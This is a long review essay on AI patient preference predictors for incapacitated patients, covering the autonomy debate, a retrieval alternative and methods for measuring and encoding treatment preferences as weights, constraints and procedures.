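Annoni leaves aside whether a P4 can identify preferences and disputes the first two steps. In his view, autonomy includes taking part in the decision, which an unconscious patient cannot do. He argues that if giving an unconscious patient what she would have wanted respects her autonomy, the same should be true of a conscious patient. A doctor could then secretly give a conscious patient a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it, and claim to have respected her autonomy.

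Earp and colleagues reply that a conscious patient's own choice comes first, and that deceiving her undermines it. An incapacitated patient has no current choice to undermine, so doctors should look for an advance directive and, if there is none, for her more general values. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees. They argue that if only explicit consent at the time counted, following an advance directive or treating an unconscious person in an emergency would violate autonomy. They also deny ever reducing autonomy to satisfying preferences.

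Their answer to the placebo case is convincing, because the doctor could have asked the conscious patient, whereas nobody can ask Ruth. But Marchegiani reports a further reply from Annoni, that the patient must have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination. Signing a directive is such an act, but having an inclination that someone later detects in the patient's emails is not. The two differ, because Ruth might have disliked hospitals all her life and still have decided, when the time came, to accept a ventilator for her daughter's sake.

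Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of autonomy that Benzinger and colleagues distinguish. Autonomy as sovereignty means that the patient learns the facts, weighs them and decides, while autonomy as authenticity means that the decision fits her values. Neither a predictor nor Ruth's daughter can give Ruth sovereignty, so if only sovereignty counts, no form of substituted judgment can respect autonomy. Annoni seems willing to accept this, since he thinks his argument should change how clinicians justify substituted judgment in general.

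He still sees reasons to build a P4, writing in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) that it could honour a patient's unique identity and ease the emotional and mental burden on relatives. He and Earp's group could therefore support the same software while disagreeing about how much authority its output should have. Ruth's doctors must follow a refusal she made while competent, but a prediction is only evidence about her that they may weigh against other evidence. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using predictors to improve decisions about a patient's best interests. That would suit England and Wales, where whoever decides must already consider the patient's past wishes, and nobody would have to claim that the software was exercising her autonomy.

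Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that respecting autonomy means understanding a patient's reasons, and that only another autonomous agent can do this fully. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 only has to supply information. If relatives know that a patient would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can follow his wish without knowing his reasons. This is a good answer as long as a person makes the decision.

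Another critic, Schwan, asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. These can differ. A patient who wanted to live might have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues think the P4 should go by her values, so she would get the drip. That seems humane here, but it would let people dismiss an unwelcome refusal as mere fear. Going by values also makes a P4 harder to test, because accuracy studies compare predictions with people's choices, not with what their deeper values imply.

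### What emails and posts reveal

Critics also doubt that a person's online life is a good guide to her medical wishes. Rahimzadeh points out that many people post only the version of their life they want others to see. In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), the intensive care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya warn that posts, text messages and blogs are often misleading or "entirely disconnected from genuine medical values".

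Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could learn from interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. They also partly defend the use of social media. People who feel able to express their "true self" online tend to post more often and reveal more, so software might be able to tell whose posts are sincere. But even a sincere post about a divorce may not help predict whether the person would want a ventilator.

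They add that advance care planning has a similar weakness, because people may stress family or religion to make a good impression. That is true, but in a planning conversation the patient at least knows she is talking about her own treatment. Someone who jokes to a friend that she would rather die than live in a nursing home is not instructing her doctors.

Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance which of their data a P4 may use. If a patient never chose, a relative could consent for her, or developers could use only public material. Using only public material would protect her private messages but leave the model with the posts she wrote for an audience. Running the model on local computers would keep her data away from outside companies but would not make the data more relevant.

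### The majority's opinion in the patient's voice

Starke and Jox worry that a P4 could use a patient's favourite phrases while giving the most common answer in the text it was first trained on. Her family might trust the answer because it sounded like her. Marchegiani adds that a plea in her own style, such as "please just let me go", could be very distressing to read. Another model could reword the output in neutral language, which would remove the imitation, but the output would still give the most common answer.

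Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem. Developers can adjust how strongly the patient's data changes the model, and only experiments will show whether that is enough. Researchers would have to test accuracy separately for people with unusual wishes, because a model that always gave the majority's answer could still score well overall.

Starke and Jox later helped build the predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. That predictor learned from survey answers and did not imitate anyone's voice, so its accuracy does not show whether a P4 would reflect the individual.

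### Whether a predictor would push relatives aside

Starke and Jox doubt that relatives will ever feel able, or be allowed, to overrule a P4 that proves more accurate than they are. Its prediction would then determine treatment in practice, even if a relative signed the form. Other critics expect relatives who disagree with the prediction to face a heavier burden of proof.

Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional. Relatives could decline to see its prediction, but it should be used by default if the patient is known to have wanted it. Earp and colleagues point out that doctors already expect relatives who disagree with them to give reasons. A conflicting prediction might help a daughter notice that grief or money worries were influencing her. It might also support a son who had always deferred to an authoritarian father and now had to decide for him.

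One of the paper's anonymous reviewers objected that relatives might feel obliged to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and recommend starting with small studies that ask relatives whether they felt pressured to defer. Relatives in the pilot by Thiha and colleagues did not simply defer to the AI agent, but they were answering hypothetical questions, without a doctor waiting for a decision.

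A prediction of the patient's own choice is also irrelevant if she wanted her family to decide, as many patients do in family-centred traditions. But for a patient with no relatives, a P4 would displace nobody and might provide the only evidence about her as an individual.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani holds a P4 to two standards. Its output should be as close as possible to what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on evidence of her own values. She argues that a P4 is never the right tool for meeting both:

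1. Either the patient's messages, posts and records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, or they do not.
2. If they do, her relatives and doctors can examine that evidence directly, so the P4 is unnecessary. It is also worse than the evidence, because training strips out whom she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking.
3. If they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, so the P4 is unhelpful. It may also mislead relatives, who will think the answer comes from her.
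4. A P4 is therefore either unnecessary or unhelpful.

She illustrates this with a woman left unconscious and brain-damaged by a car crash, who would be completely paralysed if she survived. If the woman had told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than complete paralysis, her family would need only that statement. The P4 would produce an answer even if she had never mentioned the subject.

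Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. The woman might have spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but recently confided her doubts to a friend while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A P4 would probably reproduce the view she had expressed more often. Developers can give important sources more weight in training, but that would not help here because she expressed both views in private conversations.

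An example from Earp and colleagues supports the claim that a P4 is unnecessary when there is good evidence of the patient's wishes. They imagine a P4 whose explanation cites an email John wrote in June 1990 about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. In it, John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Current methods cannot reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular document, and the email might be made up. A careful doctor would have to look for it, and once she found it, the prediction would add little.

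But what a person has said and chosen can help predict their wishes even when no single remark or choice settles the question. In the study of kidney allocation by Dickerson and colleagues, a small neural network predicted people's later choices fairly well from 20 earlier ones, although no single choice revealed the person's rule. Ruth may likewise have made hundreds of remarks about independence and none about ventilators, or she may have answered questions about strokes and then suffered a head injury. In either case, somebody would have to infer her wishes from what she had said, and Marchegiani does not show that relatives would always do this better than a model.

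When there is no direct evidence, a P4's helpfulness depends on which of the two standards matters more. A guess from population patterns does not rest on Ruth's own values, but it could still be right more often than her daughter. In a footnote, Marchegiani accepts that this is an empirical question, and that greater accuracy than surrogates would give a prima facie case for using a P4. She adds that a P4 would also have to outperform her own alternative by enough to make up for being less transparent. The second half of the dilemma therefore depends on test results that do not exist yet.

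Her warning about misleading relatives still applies, though developers could reduce the danger by asking the model the same question before and after training it on Ruth's data. If the predicted chance that Ruth would refuse a ventilator moved only from 70% to 71%, her daughter should know that the answer came almost entirely from other people's data. A larger change would be more informative, but it could still reflect something irrelevant, such as Ruth's writing style.

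### Retrieving what the patient wrote

Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which searches for the patient's own statements and makes no prediction. The software divides her messages, posts and records into passages and keeps the date and source of each. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a doctor asks whether the patient would want to stay alive with severe brain damage, a language model rewrites the question as two opposite statements. The software finds the passages closest to each statement and shows them word for word, with links to the originals.

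In Marchegiani's sample output, the evidence against treatment includes the patient's registration as an organ donor and an email telling her sister that being hooked up to machines was not living. The evidence for treatment includes a message about not wanting to leave her children alone and an email telling a new colleague that faith was a big part of who she was.

Some of this sorting is doubtful. Agreeing to donate organs after death does not mean refusing treatment while alive. The remark about faith counts in favour of life support only if we assume that religious people want it, and the retriever was meant to avoid such generalisations about groups. A similarity search may also confuse a refusal with a request and put the passage on the wrong side. If the program showed the ten closest passages for each side, a one-sided record could look balanced.

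Relatives could at least see these mistakes, which they could not do with a P4. But quoting messages in full might expose private matters, such as an affair or a friend's secrets, so Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the passages first. Mixed evidence might also leave the family undecided. She considers this a strength, because a single answer would hide the patient's real uncertainty, though mixed evidence would do less to relieve a daughter already struggling with the decision.

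The dilemma overstates the choice between the two tools, because they could be combined. Marchegiani points out that in the interview study Earp and colleagues cite in support of the P4, the researchers put each interview in the model's prompt and did no fine-tuning, so the study is weak evidence for a fine-tuned P4. But it suggests a way to combine the tools. A retriever could select the relevant passages, and a language model could then make a prediction and quote the passages it had used. Researchers could test whether showing relatives the prediction as well as the passages changes their accuracy.

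### Drafting a directive for the patient to correct

Most of these problems become easier if the patient can still answer questions. Ballantyne and Style suggested that a P4 could fill in an advance directive for someone who still has capacity. The patient would then approve or change each answer, with family help if she wanted it. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya proposed a similar P4-assisted living will.

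If the draft predicted that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, she might change it to allow a short trial. Doctors would then have a decision from Ruth herself, which meets Annoni's demand for an act of self-determination. It would no longer matter much whether the draft came from her emails or from the majority's opinion, because doctors would follow the directive on her authority. She could strike out anything the software had inferred from a joke. Where the software had found no evidence, it could leave the answer blank for her to fill in. Her daughter could read the result and raise questions years before an emergency.

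Ruth's corrections would also measure the predictor's accuracy. If she changed eight of 40 answers, the P4 was right 80% of the time, and her doctors could take this into account if they later needed a prediction on something the directive did not cover. The figure would be too high if she had approved some answers without thinking. A fluent draft makes that more likely, so it might be better to ask her the most important questions before showing her the predictions.

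An interview might produce a better draft than emails would. McFarland notes in *AI-powered psychotherapy as a model for improving disclosure and substitute judgment* that therapy patients have been more willing to disclose personal information to AI systems. He offers this as a reason to reconsider whether AI predictors are incompatible with autonomy, but does not claim that they definitely respect it. Being frank with a therapy program does not mean agreeing to its use in a decision about life support, so developers would still need the person's permission.

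A drafted directive cannot help someone who has already lost capacity or who never looks at the draft. It can also go out of date, and will repeat any mistaken beliefs Ruth has about resuscitation unless somebody corrects them. Mertes, one of the P4's critics, asks why anyone should use a predictor when a directive would be enough. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouraging people to write directives have had limited success, and that automatic drafts could lead more people to complete them. That is plausible, but it depends on whether people avoid directives because they dislike paperwork or because they dislike thinking about death.

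### What patients, relatives and doctors think

Until recently, this debate involved few of the people it concerns. A 2023 review, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, analysed 44 publications, only one of which drew on empirical research. By October 2025, 18 years after the first proposal, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*. Survey participants are therefore judging a description of a tool they have never used.

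Wendler, who had helped to propose the original predictor, led a 2016 survey of patients. Most supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, but they preferred to follow their surrogate's prediction if it differed from the predictor's.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 Americans who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one of them (81%) moderately or strongly supported using a predictor, again on condition that it improved accuracy. One said a predictor would provide a road map, adding, "It's not saying it's going to make a decision for you." The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some participants feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that predictions might be biased against minorities. The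 sample was small, and clinicians had chosen whom to invite, so the 81% is not a reliable estimate for surrogates in general.

These surrogates thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision, including whether to use a predictor. Patients in earlier research gave more weight to their own preferences. Earp and colleagues propose making the tool optional for relatives, which would largely settle this conflict in their favour unless the patient had left instructions.

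Doctors were more hesitant. Benzinger and colleagues surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, who often treat patients without capacity. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace how the program had reached its conclusion. A fine-tuned P4 would have trouble meeting that demand, while a retriever would come closer. Nearly all the doctors also wrote comments about the opportunities and risks:

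| Opportunity | Doctors | Risk | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Too much reliance on the tool | 55 |
| General benefits to the process | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

Only three doctors saw no risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities. One warned of discrimination against disabled people, because many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, but people who have one often report a good quality of life and want full treatment. Another wrote that irrational decisions are "sometimes also legitimate".

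The questionnaire described a program that used training data from other patients and characteristics from the medical record, so some fears about lost individuality may not apply to a P4. The doctors came from an online panel and were probably more comfortable with technology than most, which makes their hesitation more striking.

For *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (2024), Maris, Koçar and colleagues interviewed 24 patients with heart conditions, 15 in the Netherlands and nine in Germany. The interviews were about AI advice on implanting a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, rather than about preference prediction. Patients considered four scenarios that gave AI an increasing role, and all 24 rejected the last, in which the doctor was absent from the consultation. Many welcomed AI as a check on tired or opinionated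 doctors, but one feared becoming "just patient 326 out of the system".

These patients could speak for themselves, so their answers do not show what they would want if unconscious. Their reasons are still relevant, because they wanted a doctor to work out with them how a treatment fitted into their lives. A predictor cannot have that conversation with an unconscious patient, but a doctor could have it with her relatives before they see a prediction.

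### What approval can justify

Survey results can help a hospital decide whether a predictor is worth testing, and they can reveal objections its designers missed, but they cannot show that its predictions are accurate. Patients and surrogates mostly approved on the assumption that a predictor would improve accuracy, so their approval would not apply to a tool that turned out to be no more accurate than a relative.

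A majority also cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. If 80% of patients approve of preference predictors, using one on Ruth for that reason means inferring from other people's wishes that she would want it. Critics object to predictors because they make this kind of inference. Widespread disapproval would not settle the matter either, since Ruth might want a predictor even if most people did not.

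Her own approval is different because she has the right to decide how others should choose for her. While she has capacity, a doctor could ask whether she wants a predictor, which of her messages it may use, and whether her daughter may overrule it.

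## Methods for measuring preferences and building them into a recommendation

Ruth might tell her doctor that she would rather be at home than live a little longer. To act on this, an AI system needs a measure of "a little", because two more weeks of life might not persuade her to go into hospital but another year might. Health economists have measured trade-offs like this for decades, so a system can use such preferences as numbers. Other values, such as a refusal of treatment or a wish about who decides, don't work as numbers and have to be entered as rules.

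### Trading years or risk for health

The time trade-off is one of two standard methods for valuing a state of health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. An interviewer describes the state and offers a choice between, say, ten years in it and a shorter life in full health, then varies the shorter time until the person has no preference. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of frequent headaches. If someone considers ten years with headaches exactly as good as seven years without them, living with headaches has a value of 7/10, or 0.7.

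The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between staying in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills at once. The expected utility of the treatment is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. So if the person has no preference between the two when p is 0.8, the state has a value of 0.8.

The standard gamble is harder to answer than the time trade-off because many people have difficulty with probabilities. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* describes a weakness of the time trade-off, which combines how good a state is with how long it lasts and works only if the value of the state does not depend on its duration. Alice might refuse to trade away any of the months before her granddaughter's birth but gladly trade many of the months after it, in which case no single figure would describe her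 preferences.

Public bodies want averages because they mostly use these methods to compare treatments they might pay for. *EQ-5D population norms for England* describes the current British values for a standard health questionnaire, which come from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. Nigeria's first set of values, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, also comes from 1,200 interviews, and gives the most weight to pain and the least to self-care. A system that used such averages to advise Ruth would still be using a default, based on the public's preferences instead of the programmer's.

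### Choosing between treatments

The discrete choice experiment, which Cheng and colleagues used to test GPT-4, is closer to Ruth's real decision because she chooses between whole treatments. A statistical model then estimates from her choices how much each feature matters to her. The model assumes that a treatment's value V is a weighted sum of its features:

V = (weight × months of life) + (weight × days in hospital) + (weight × severe side effects)

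The chance that she chooses treatment A over treatment B is then:

1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

If the two options have equal value, the chance that the patient chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's value is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The analyst looks for the weights that make the patient's actual choices most likely.

Suppose Ruth and another patient, Victor, have both answered enough questions for an estimate. "Severe side effects" counts as 1 if the treatment causes them and 0 if not.

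| | Months of life | Days in hospital | Severe side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 14 | 40 | 1 |
| Treatment B | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Ruth's weights | 0.2 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Victor's weights | 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.5 |

For Ruth, A is worth 2.8 − 2.0 − 1.0 = −0.2 and B is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the chance that she would choose A is about 18%. For Victor, A is worth 5.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 4.3 and B is worth 3.6 − 0.2 = 3.4, so the chance that he would choose A is about 71%. A system should recommend B to Ruth and A to Victor, even though the medical facts are the same.

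The ratio between two weights shows what trade a person would accept. Ruth would accept up to four extra days in hospital for an extra month of life (0.2 / 0.05), and Victor would accept up to 20. Avoiding severe side effects is worth five months of life to her and about five weeks to him. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently a person answers, so someone who chose at random would have weights close to zero.

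Estimating one person's weights takes many questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, needed about 40 per participant, even with an algorithm that chose each question based on earlier answers. Their participants compared goals for the US system that allocates donor hearts, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and better survival after a transplant. Forty questions may be too many for someone who is very ill. Modelling preferences as a weighted sum is a simplification, but the team proved that without some such restriction, the amount of information needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

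### From a questionnaire to a treatment rule

An individualised treatment rule takes a patient's characteristics and returns a recommended treatment. Statisticians usually choose the rule that gives the best average result on one outcome, such as symptom relief. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, developed a version for two outcomes that uses each patient's own balance between them. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a lecture by one of the method's inventors and two colleagues, explain that patients could not set the weights directly without special training. The method therefore works from a questionnaire:

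1. The patient answers yes-or-no questions about treatment.
2. A statistical model uses the answers to estimate a hidden preference, h.
3. Other models, fitted to trial data, predict two outcomes for this patient under each treatment: symptom relief (y) and freedom from side effects (z).
4. Each treatment gets the score Φ(h) × y + (1 − Φ(h)) × z, where Φ converts h into a number between 0 and 1.
5. The rule recommends the treatment with the higher score.

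If Φ(h) is 0.75, symptom relief counts three times as much as freedom from side effects. Butler and colleagues also proved that, when there are two treatments, some weighted sum will give the right recommendation for anyone who always prefers a treatment that is better on both outcomes. But the weights may have to vary with the patient's situation. For Alice, the weight on survival would have to change with her chance of living until the birth.

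The team applied the method to CATIE, an American trial of schizophrenia drugs. Newer drugs tended to do better on symptoms and an older one, perphenazine, on side effects, and the combined rule recommended a mixture between the two extremes. The preferences came from nine questions about attitudes to medication. Answers like these can show that one patient minds side effects more than another does, but not the rate, such as three to one, at which she would trade symptom relief against side effects. That rate depends on how the statisticians assume preferences are spread across patients.

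Preferences can also change during a long illness. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) give the example of a student with epilepsy who gives up driving so he can take less medication and think clearly, then reverses the decision after moving to the suburbs. Their method repeats the questionnaire at each stage of treatment and can compare more than two treatments, but they have tested it only in simulations.

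Measuring preferences will not improve the advice if the treatments hardly differ. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (2022) used data from a head and neck cancer trial that compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus the drug panitumumab. The researchers estimated rules for three sets of preference weights, but found no significant difference between an individualised rule and giving every patient the combination.

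Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, infer the weight patients give each outcome from doctors' decisions, without using questionnaires. They assume that doctors try, with some mistakes, to do what is best for each patient by that patient's own standards. The inferred weights could therefore reflect a hospital's habits rather than its patients' wishes, as could the output of a model trained on past treatment.

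### Setting the weights afterwards

The AI Clinician learned from a single reward, survival. With several rewards, developers can leave the weight of each open until a patient arrives. In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) worked out the best treatment for every possible set of weights. Using what they call "inverse preference elicitation", a doctor can then show the patient the range of preferences for which each drug is best.

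They also used the CATIE data to compare four drugs on symptoms and weight gain in patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. For patients who cared only about symptoms, olanzapine was best, unless their symptoms were fairly mild, when risperidone was better. Ziprasidone was best for patients who cared only about weight gain, and risperidone also suited many patients who cared about both. Quetiapine was not the best choice at any balance of the two, so a doctor could leave it out without asking the patient about her preferences, at least if she cares only about symptoms and weight gain. The results are only an illustration, because the analysis did not measure statistical uncertainty or correct for missing data.

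With this approach, patients don't have to state a precise weight. If Victor can see that his preferences are well inside the range for one drug, he doesn't need to pin them down any further. If they are close to a boundary, the two drugs are about equally good for him, and he can choose between them based on something else, such as how often he has to take a tablet.

A slider between two goals can mislead because the meaning of its middle setting depends on how each goal is scaled. Lizotte and colleagues measured symptoms and body weight in percentiles, so the middle setting gave one percentile of each equal weight. When they multiplied the body-weight score by 50, the middle setting made one percentile of body weight worth 50 of symptoms. The same three drugs appeared in the same order along the slider, but the ranges of settings for two of them shrank to almost nothing. A patient who chose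 the middle because she cared about both goals would have been recommended ziprasidone. A safer slider would be labeled with the trade itself, such as how much weight gain she would accept for a given improvement in symptoms.

### Language models with adjustable goals

Developers usually train a language model towards a single average of people's preferences. Recent work tries to let users set their own weights for different preferences without retraining the model, which is how *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) defines the task. One way is to write the weights into the prompt, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a list of numbers before the user's question and rewards the model during training for matching its answers to them. This goes further than the prompting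 remedies that Basu tried, which left the model unchanged.

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* that the reward models used in training have the same structure as the formula for choosing between two options. Developers could in principle train a model on patients' choices between treatments, much as they now train it on users' choices between answers.

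Some pairs of goals conflict too rarely to need a slider. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often two goals favoured different answers to the same question. This happened in about 3% of cases for helpfulness and correctness, and one model could improve both. It happened in 77% for helpfulness and brevity, and improving one usually made the other somewhat worse. The measure worked on human ratings but failed on GPT-4's ratings, where long and repetitive answers distorted the scores.

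Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring patients' preferences in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They surveyed 335 people with experience of mental illness, 62.7% of whom rated empathy as the most important quality in a therapist. A chatbot trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy but 47.8% on safety. One trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Simulated patients judged these comparisons, but clinicians also preferred a later version to the untrained model when they did not know which had written each answer.

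That later version had four more goals, and its safety advantage over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues think that adding goals left less training pressure on each one, including safety.

None of these systems would solve Ruth's problem yet, because their weights apply to qualities of an answer, such as warmth or brevity. An 80% weight on harmlessness doesn't specify how many days in hospital she would accept for another month of life. Developers would need training examples in which the recommended treatment changes with the patient's weights, and a test of whether it changes by the right amount.

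### Weights, constraints and procedures

Ruth's dislike of hospital is a weight, because enough extra life could outweigh it. Suppose another patient, Grace, refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, even if she would die without one. Her refusal is a constraint, because no benefit can outweigh it. Haruko wants her doctor to speak to her son before anything else happens. Her wish is a procedure. It concerns how people reach the decision and could fit any treatment.

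Coding Grace's refusal of transfusion as a weight would produce bad advice. Suppose a system scores each option by its percentage chance of survival and subtracts 5 points for a transfusion. An operation has a 98% survival rate with transfusion and 90% without. The scores are 93 and 90, so the system recommends transfusion. Raising the penalty to 20 points fixes this case, because the scores become 78 and 90. But in an emergency where the survival rates are 90% with transfusion and 40% without, the scores are 70 and 40, so the system would override Grace's refusal in just the situation she made it for.

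A huge penalty causes a different error. With a penalty of 10,000 points, a 1% chance that somebody gives Grace blood by mistake would lower an operation's score by 100 points, the full value of certain survival. The system would advise against nearly any surgery, although Grace may be quite willing to have an operation without blood. A constraint would remove transfusion from the list of options but keep the operation.

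The choice formula could not estimate how much weight Grace gives to avoiding a transfusion. If she rejected every option that involved one, a larger penalty would always fit her answers slightly better than a smaller one, so no finite number would be the best estimate. The formula also gives every option some chance of being chosen, including the transfusions that Grace refuses outright.

Some software already makes this distinction. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, keep a user's weights separate from a list of rules. The software rejects options that break a hard rule and deducts points from those that break a soft one. In other systems the distinction is less clear. He and colleagues start with a strict limit on how far a model may stray from the user's preferences, then replace it with a penalty to make training manageable, and state that the two are not equivalent.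 *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), on scoring AI systems, allows safety up to 55% of the total weight but makes clear that this is a trade-off and not a veto, so the other criteria could outweigh it. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) points out that users of an adjustable model could turn down the weight on harmlessness, and recommends that developers restrict the settings where needed.

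Recording a weight as a constraint is also a mistake. A patient who says "I never want to be on a machine" may be thinking of years on a ventilator, and might accept one for two days after an operation. Before recording a constraint, a doctor should test it by asking, "Would you refuse even if you would otherwise die?" Grace's doctor would also need to know whether she objects to getting back her own blood, collected during surgery. The system must let the patient withdraw a constraint at any time.

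Haruko's wish that her son hear about the options first cannot be represented as a weight. The formula depends only on the difference in value between two options, and her wish applies whichever one she ends up with, so it would add the same amount to both values and cancel out. The software needs a step instead, such as withholding the prognosis and the recommendation from Haruko until a clinician confirms that the conversation with her son has taken place. Someone should also ask her in advance what to do if he can't be reached.

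### Whether the answers can be trusted

Ruth has probably never considered how many days in hospital she would accept for an extra month of life. Critics argue that people like her have no such preference until they are asked, and construct one while answering. This is often true, but she would also have to construct one in an ordinary consultation, probably with less time to think. Doctors can give her the facts first and repeat some of the questions a few days later to see whether her answers change.

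A rough answer may also be good enough. With Ruth's other weights unchanged, treatment A would become the better choice only if her weight for a month of life rose from 0.2 to above 0.5, so her estimate could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the recommendation. Victor's recommendation would change only if his weight for a month fell from 0.4 to below 0.22.

Framing is a more serious problem, because two reasonable methods, the time trade-off and the standard gamble, typically produce different values for the same state of health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how strongly people disliked losses, how they distorted probabilities and how they valued additional years of life. After they corrected for all three, the methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states tested. This suggests that both methods measure something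 real. But if Ruth strongly dislikes gambling with her life, she may want her doctors to respect that, and then correcting for it would make the advice worse.

Even official values depend on the method. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the worst health state on the questionnaire scores −0.567 in the current British value set and −0.285 in an earlier English one. A negative score means worse than being dead. The two sets differ in whom the researchers asked, which tasks they used and how they analysed the answers, so framing may explain only part of the gap.

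Interviewers can reduce some framing effects by reversing the order of the options and recording how often a person chooses each one, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) recommends. If Ruth's choice changes with the order, her doctor knows she has no clear preference between the two options. The questions should also fit her situation. *The time horizon matters* notes that most time trade-off studies appear to use ten years, which makes little sense for someone with months to live.

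Another criticism of public values is that they often come from healthy people, who are bad at imagining illness. For *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, members of the British public read descriptions of life with a genetic disease that makes the skin blister, and said how many of ten years of life they would give up to avoid it. Such answers can be defended as a guide to spending public money, since the public pays, but they are a poor basis for advising a patient who has the disease and can answer for herself. Patients also have to imagine states they have not experienced, though, such as life after major surgery. Talking to people who have had the operation could help, as could starting a treatment that can be stopped and asking the patient again after a few weeks.

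Recording a preference as a number also leaves out the reason for it. Ruth's weight of −0.05 for a day in hospital could mean that she is afraid of dying there, or that nobody else can feed her dog. If the reason is the dog, a neighbour could feed it. Her weight might then change to −0.01, and the chance that she would choose treatment A would rise from 18% to 43%. A system that had only the number could not suggest asking the neighbour.

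The remedy is to keep Ruth's own words next to the number. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's estimates of people's preferences into short reasons that they can read and edit. A language model drafts the reasons, so Ruth would have to confirm that they are hers. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, instead offer a conversation guide in which clinicians check what the patient understands about the illness, explore what matters most to her and only then go through the options. The guide is mainly about whether to use AI in someone's care, and they had not yet tried it in practice.

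### Letting a language model read the patient's own words

Ruth might not need to answer 40 questions if a language model could read her account of what she wants. But if the model is asked for a recommendation straight away, it can mention her wishes without adjusting its advice in proportion, as Basu found, and her doctor cannot see how much they counted.

A model can instead translate Ruth's words into weights and let a formula rank the options. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a language model turns a description of someone's priorities into weights, a weighted sum picks the best option from a list, and the model revises the weights over several rounds. Ruth's doctor could read and correct the weights. But the model has to guess a number such as −0.05 from a statement like "I'd rather be at home."

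Tiwari and colleagues handle the guess more carefully, with a program that keeps 200 candidate sets of weights and updates how likely each one is whenever the user writes something. It then looks for the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the options. If nearly all the likely weights put treatment B first for Ruth, it can stop asking. In tests with simulated investors choosing portfolios, this gave better recommendations in the first few rounds than a language model alone, though mixing question types made the later rounds less stable. They have not tested it on medical decisions.

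Free-text explanations may add little to the accuracy of the weights. Zilberstein and colleagues let participants explain their choices in their own words, then gave language models both the choices and the explanations. None of the models predicted people's answers better than the simple weighted sum. Explanations are probably more useful for finding what the questions left out, such as Alice's condition or Grace's refusal.

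Using a language model in place of the patient is much riskier. Boresta and colleagues had models from the Qwen3.5 family play patients, doctors and managers, and choose between ways of running an emergency department. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Waiting times and opening hours helped predict the choices better than order alone in only two of the six combinations of model and role. In a separate test on clinic appointments, models playing intake staff, care providers and schedulers rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime. Letting the models discuss their ratings could erase the differences between roles.

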